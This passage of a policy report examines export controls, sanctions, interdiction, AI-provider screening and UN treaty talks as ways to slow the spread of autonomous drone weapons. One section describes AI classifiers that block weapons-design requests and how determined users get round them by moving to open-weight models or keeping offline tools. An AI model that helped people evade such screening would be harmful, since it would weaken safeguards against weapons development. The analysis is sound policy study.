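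Human crews fly these aircraft remotely, so the new policy does little directly to spread autonomous targeting. It may do more damage as a precedent. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could help justify relaxing them for missiles too. CSIS would welcome further relaxation and argues that the regime needs radical reform to get past its presumption of denial.

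The United States loosened its export rules for small drones in two steps. In January 2026 the Commerce Department made it easier to export less sensitive civilian drones to allies and partners, according to Fenwick's *BIS Eases Export Control Requirements for Certain Commercial Drones*. A broader rule took effect on 13 August. Steptoe's *Critical updates to certain US export controls for UAVs* explains that civilian drones that fly for less than three hours and less than 300 km can now go to most countries without a licence. The old limit of 30 minutes restricted most commercial models.

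The department kept stricter controls on drones that carry certain thermal cameras, lasers or precise navigation instruments, to prevent adversaries from buying a cheap drone just to remove an expensive sensor. It also still requires licences for certain military buyers, and a drone can count as military if it has even one feature that its maker added for an armed force and that civilian versions lack. This looks like a sensible compromise, since buyers could already get similar drones elsewhere but have fewer sources for the best sensors.

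The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary group of 42 states that coordinates export controls on conventional arms, much as the MTCR does for missiles. It was founded in 1996 to replace CoCom, which ran the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc. Its munitions list covers drones designed or modified for military use, along with equipment for finding and tracking targets. Its dual-use list covers high-performance thermal cameras and longer-endurance civilian drones. But China and Iran are not members, and Russia, which is, can block any addition to the lists because the group decides by consensus. Since 2022, some of the other members have introduced new controls together without waiting for consensus.

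### Are targeting software and trained models controlled?

Software usually needs an export licence if someone wrote or modified it for a weapon. The Wassenaar munitions list includes software specially designed for the weapons it lists. The American munitions list goes further and names flight-control systems that let drones swarm or let armed drones coordinate their targeting. But a program that finds lorries in aerial video for a traffic survey is not military software, even though a drone maker could adapt it. The Wassenaar dual-use list also exempts software that is in the public domain.

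The closest precedent for controlling a recognition tool is a narrow US rule that began as a temporary measure in January 2020. It introduced a licence requirement for certain software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images.

In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, added the trained parameters of some advanced AI models to its control list. The rule applied only to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. It exempted all open-weight models, and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. A recognition model small enough to run on a drone takes a tiny fraction of that computation to train. The Trump administration later decided not to enforce the rule.

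On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and attributes it to fears about hacking, not weapons design. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

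The order's legal basis is uncertain. The department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. If courts accept the government's reading of the law, the government could use the same power against a model that is good at designing weapons.

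The table shows how the MTCR and the American rules treat some typical goods. It simplifies the American rules, which also depend on the buyer and the destination.

| Item | MTCR | American rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reaper | Category I | Military licence, reviewed like a fighter aircraft |
| Shahed-type attack drone | Category II | Military licence |
| Civilian drone, under 3 hours and 300 km | Not listed | No licence for most countries |
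| The same drone with a controlled thermal camera | Not listed | Licence for most countries |
| Small AI processor | Not listed | No licence for most countries, but restricted for Russia |
| Recognition software made for a small attack drone | Not listed | Military licence |
| Published general-purpose recognition model | Not listed | No licence |

### How much time can a control buy?

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, offers a framework for thinking about controls on any dangerous AI capability. An actor wants to acquire the capability if it is worth more to them than it costs. Once a leading developer has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it tends to get cheaper because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors therefore want it each year, even if nobody's motives change.

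Governments will tolerate some of these actors having the capability, but not others. As costs fall, the number of actors they won't tolerate grows, and so does the work of monitoring and stopping them. Enforcement fails if that work exceeds what governments can sustain. A control can therefore weaken even if no one repeals it or finds new ways to smuggle. Sytsma finds that failure requires three conditions at once, and that policy can influence two of them.

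In this framework, export controls work by raising the cost of the capability again. They affect actors who can barely afford it, but have little effect on those who value it far more than it costs. Sytsma concludes that they delay the spread for a limited time. Governments can extend that delay by choosing enforcement that doesn't become much more expensive as the number of actors rises. For example, a rule that a few chipmakers apply at the factory should scale better than one that needs an investigator for every suspicious buyer.

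The following calculation is the author's own illustration and is not part of Sytsma's framework. Suppose the cost of a capability halves every h years, and a buyer with a fixed budget is waiting until the price falls far enough. A control that multiplies the cost by m makes the buyer wait for another log2(m) halvings, so:

delay in years = h × log2(m)

If a control raises costs fourfold, they must halve twice to return to their original level. This delays the buyer by two years if costs halve every year (h = 1), and by six years if they halve every three years (h = 3). The same control therefore causes a much shorter delay when the technology is getting cheaper quickly. It doesn't delay a buyer who can already afford the higher price.

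The relevant cost is that of the whole weapon. A Lancet costs about $50,000, so a control that raised the price of its $500 processor to $2,000 would make the weapon only 3% more expensive. Falling costs would cancel that increase in about 16 days if they halve every year, or about 47 days if they halve every three years.

A rise in the processor's price affects a cheap drone more. A $300 Molniya costs $549 with a $249 processor, and would cost $1,296 if the processor's price quadrupled. The delay would then be about 1.2 or 3.7 years. But the maker could avoid most of that cost by fitting a simple contrast tracker instead, in which case the control would make the drone less capable without delaying it.

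### Controls on AI processors

American chip controls mainly target the powerful processors used in data centres. These controls could slow the spread of autonomous targeting by making it harder to train the large AI models that write guidance software. They do little to restrict the drones' own recognition models, which developers can train on much smaller machines.

There is good evidence that chip controls have raised costs for Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. It is less clear how much the controls have delayed these companies. The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the leading closed models in early December 2026. Even if the controls caused the whole gap, they would have delayed the free release of a capable coding model by only a few months.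 Without them, the gap might have been smaller, or Chinese companies might have taken the lead.

American export rules for advanced chips have both loosened and tightened in 2026. In January, the United States replaced its presumption against selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China with case-by-case review. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States and checks on customers and remote users. In May, the Commerce Department confirmed that a subsidiary needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates if its parent is based in a country under an American arms embargo, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

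Besides smuggling, companies can get around the controls by renting restricted chips in a foreign data centre without importing them. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes such renting as a critical gap, and the bill on remote access would help to close it.

Governments could extend the controls to the small modules that run on drones. Such controls would apply closer to the weapon, but many more legitimate customers would need licences, and a drone programme needs too few modules to stand out among them. A lighter measure would require Nvidia and its main distributors to check who is placing large orders. This would miss armed groups that buy a few dozen modules at retail prices, but it could raise the cost of supplying a factory that builds thousands of drones.

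### Sanctions on drone parts

Sanctions raise the price of a part because the buyer has to pay intermediaries for their work and risk. They can also cause delays, wrong deliveries and fakes, which disrupt a factory's production even if it eventually gets what it ordered.

Some of the best evidence on prices comes from a 2025 study by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. It found that the prices of export-controlled goods that China sold to Russia rose by an average of 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sold to other countries. Part of the difference could be because Russia bought better versions of the same goods. If sanctions caused all of it, they made the goods about 1.7 times as expensive. By the formula above, that increase would delay a buyer with a fixed budget by about nine months if costs halve every year, and by a little over two years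 if they halve every three.

Russia's government considers its war in Ukraine vital, and it has paid the higher prices instead of keeping to a fixed budget. KSE Institute estimated that Russia's imports of the goods it most needed for weapons were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. The Geran-4 that Ukraine shot down in August 2026 contained a newly made American chip, which shows that some supply lines still work quickly.

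Pressure on banks seems to have worked better than pressure on individual traders, at least for a time. In December 2023 the United States threatened to sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's war industry. Many Chinese banks began delaying or refusing Russian payments, and China's exports to Russia dipped in early 2024. The threat worked because a large bank needs access to dollars far more than it needs Russian customers, whereas a small trader set up to sell to Russia has little other business to lose. Traders later adapted by using smaller banks and more intermediaries.

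Sanctions probably hurt poorer buyers more, because an armed group with a few million dollars a year can't absorb an 87% price rise as easily as a state can. But such a group also buys so little that it can often avoid the channels that sanctions target.

### China's own limits on drone parts

China makes most of the world's small drones and many of their motors, batteries and cameras, so its export rules could matter more than those of any Western government. In September 2023 it began to require licences for certain drone engines, thermal cameras, radars and laser designators. A year later it added some precise motion sensors and banned exports of any civilian drone that the seller knows is for military use. As written, China's rules are broader than the American ones.

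The limits have hurt Ukraine more visibly than Russia. Ukrainian manufacturers have had to buy through intermediaries or find other suppliers, which is slower and more expensive. They have also started making more parts themselves. In March 2025 the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered 1,000 small attack drones that it said were built from Ukrainian components, though the industry still depends on foreign chips and Chinese materials. Meanwhile, Chinese engines, modems and cameras are still being found in Russian drones. Beijing either cannot enforce its rules on companies that supply Russia or has chosen not to.

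China could probably do more to keep parts from armed groups, and it has some reason to, because Chinese ships also use the Red Sea. But its record on missiles suggests that it will enforce a rule most strictly when doing so serves its own interests, and other governments have little influence over when it does.

### Interdiction at sea

A navy can seize goods that the exporting country would never have refused to sell, but international law limits when it can do this. On the high seas, a warship generally needs the consent of the country where a ship is registered to board it, although it may board a stateless one. Many of the small boats that carry Iranian weapons towards Yemen are stateless.

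The July 2025 seizure of 750 tons of Houthi cargo is the best recent example of what interdiction can achieve. The seekers on board would have been harder to replace than the engines, so their loss probably delayed some of the group's missiles, though nobody has published an estimate of how long. Over a year later the Houthis still had a large stockpile, which suggests that even big seizures can only slow a client that has a committed patron and its own workshops.

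Smugglers can respond to interdiction by dividing cargoes, changing routes or moving the most valuable components by air. More fundamentally, a patron can transfer software without a physical shipment. Interdiction is therefore most useful against clients that depend on bulky or specialised hardware, and least useful against those that already build their own drones and want to make them smarter.

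### Pressure on patrons

Outside governments can reward a patron for withholding autonomous weapons or threaten to penalize it for supplying them. American pressure over the Harpy made Israel more careful about its exports from 2005, but by then China already had the weapon.

In October 2020, Canada suspended exports to Turkey of the camera that the Bayraktar TB2 drone used to find and mark targets, after reports that Azerbaijan was using the drones against Armenian forces. It cancelled the permits the following April, when an investigation found that Turkey had passed the cameras on. This was close to an ideal test of a control on a targeting sensor, since the part was specialised and one company supplied it. But a Turkish company was already developing an alternative, which the TB2 began to carry within months, and Turkey's drone exports continued to grow. The embargo may have raised Turkey's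 costs and reduced the drone's performance, but Turkey ended up with a camera that no foreign government could withhold.

Iran and Russia are even harder to pressure because they are already under heavy sanctions. A UN ban on Iranian arms exports returned in September 2025, together with other sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme, but Russia and China reject the decision as invalid. Military force has destroyed Iranian weapons and factories but has not ended the transfers. Pressure would probably work best on patrons with more to lose, such as Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Israel and Ukraine. Western governments could ask them to leave autonomous target selection out of the drones they export, or to sell it only to armies that accept outside checks on its use.

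### Screening by AI providers

An AI company can refuse to help a user design a weapon and can close the user's account. After finding people using Claude to design weapons, Anthropic added classifiers, programs that look for requests related to weapons development and block them. The company expects the classifiers to be imperfect because engineers use the same methods for civilian aircraft. For example, a request to help a drone follow a moving object could come from a film crew.

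Screening costs less than most other controls, and a company can apply it to millions of users at once. In Sytsma's terms, its cost grows slowly with the number of actors. It also reaches people export controls miss because they never buy a suspicious part.

Screening mainly pushes determined users towards open-weight models. Kimi K3's poor results in Anthropic's drone tests suggest that switching would have given them much worse results in September 2026. But this disadvantage lasts only until someone releases a better open model, which Anthropic expects to happen. Nobody has measured how long screening has delayed a real weapons project, and the group in Yemen kept its offline tools after the company banned it.

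Screening would be more effective if all the leading providers did it and shared warnings about the users they had banned. Otherwise, a user can move to the company with the weakest checks. Publishing a model's weights permanently gives up this control, so a developer would have to test the model for weapons capabilities before releasing it. Anthropic calls for more research on making open-weight models safer.

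### Proposals for new controls

Philip Chertoff's 2018 paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation*, made an early case for export controls written for autonomous weapons. Chertoff's main concern was that armed groups would acquire these weapons. A dedicated control list could apply to any drone that performs a specified function, such as selecting a target without human approval, whatever its size or range. The list would then cover small drones that the MTCR leaves out.

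A list like this could work reasonably well for finished military products. The makers of loitering munitions know what they are selling and already need licences, so governments could easily add conditions. It would work less well for parts and software. Customs officers can measure a drone's range or payload, but they can't see whether its software chooses targets, and a later update could add that ability. A definition broad enough to cover piloted drones that are one update away from autonomy would also cover agricultural and delivery drones.

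States could also borrow from nuclear and chemical weapons law. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states with nuclear weapons promise not to transfer them to anyone, and other members accept inspections of their nuclear material. A similar promise not to give autonomous weapons to armed groups would be easy to write, but inspections would be much harder to copy because autonomous weapons contain no equivalent of uranium that inspectors could measure.

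The Chemical Weapons Convention may be a better model because it also deals with ordinary industrial goods. It bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon but allows the same chemical for peaceful purposes. Its members also restrict trade in the most dangerous chemicals with countries outside the treaty. A purpose-based rule for drones would let governments prosecute someone who knowingly supplied a camera for an illegal weapon, without requiring a licence for every camera. Prosecutors would still have to prove what the seller knew, and most sellers of drone parts know very little about how their parts will be used.

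Some proposals concentrate on the most dangerous weapons. Zachary Kallenborn has argued that large armed swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction because they could kill many people and are hard to control. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest. Military powers might find these limits more acceptable because armies could still use autonomous weapons against radars, ships and tanks. Swarms require more skill and organisation than single drones, so fewer actors could build them in secret.

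A limit on anti-personnel weapons would be harder to verify because the same drone can often attack either vehicles or people, depending on what its model has been trained to recognise. An armed group could retrain the model after delivery. The limit could still influence what reputable companies develop and sell, and therefore what others can copy.

According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary, *Export controls on artificial intelligence and uncrewed aircraft systems* (2026), a February 2026 RAND report recommends focusing controls on specialised military training data instead of hardware that is available everywhere. RAND also warns that overly strict controls could weaken American manufacturers and drive other countries towards Chinese alternatives.

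Good battlefield data is scarce, and the armies that hold it have their own reasons to protect it. But to control it, a government would have to decide which data counts as military, and would struggle to prove that a finished model was trained on it. Small groups can also collect some data themselves, as the Russian freelancers did with combat footage from Ukraine. Controls on data would probably help most by preserving the quality gap between the best models and the rest.

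Export rules are unlikely to stop a competent group from building a single crude drone, because the parts are too common. Controls are more likely to slow the spread of drones in large numbers, drones that work at night or under heavy jamming, and models that rarely confuse a bus with an army lorry, since these still need things that are hard to get. Sytsma similarly concludes that, for AI in general, the inputs needed to turn a capability into harm may stay scarce after the models have become common. For drones, those inputs would include military explosives, the best thermal cameras and people who can make the whole system work. Sytsma also recommends using any delay from controls to build defences, since delay alone achieves little.

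### Where the UN talks stand

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

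The members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia maintained that the existing laws of war were enough.

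Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened over the last two days. It first became a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand, and later an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text still contained "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three. Løvold works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, but the final wording supports this account.

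The members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and to decide later whether it will be binding. The Associated Press article *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but conceded that some would focus on its shortcomings. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

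By December 2025, the treaty's expert group had reached a provisional text, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), under which states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with the laws of war. The text makes an exception for the small numbers needed for training and for developing countermeasures.

This clause would do less to stop proliferation than it appears to. A patron could argue that its drone can be used lawfully, and leave the client responsible for using it that way. The draft defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention, so it would not cover terminal guidance towards a target that a pilot has chosen. The transfer clause also doesn't mention components, trained models or help with production, and this is how a lot of the technology now spreads.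 A separate clause would require states to prevent violations by people under their jurisdiction, which could apply to some private suppliers.

The draft was never binding. In September 2026 the expert group finished a different report, which Løvold calls heavily watered down. One delegation said for the record that the report's conclusions create no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript. The November decision leaves open what the future instrument will contain, including whether it will restrict transfers.

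Existing law restricts some transfers. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, forbids members to export weapons if they know the buyer would use them for war crimes or attacks on civilians. It covers combat aircraft and missiles, categories that include some armed drones, but has no rule specific to autonomy. China is a member, but Russia, Iran and the United States are not.

Supporters of a treaty could now leave the consensus system. Governments did this to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997, and the UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by a vote in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. The landmine ban nearly ended the legal trade in those weapons, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But many armies thought they could do without landmines. Several of Russia's neighbours, including Finland, Poland and the Baltic states,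 left the landmine treaty when they felt threatened enough. Countries facing heavy jamming are likely to find autonomous drones at least as hard to give up.
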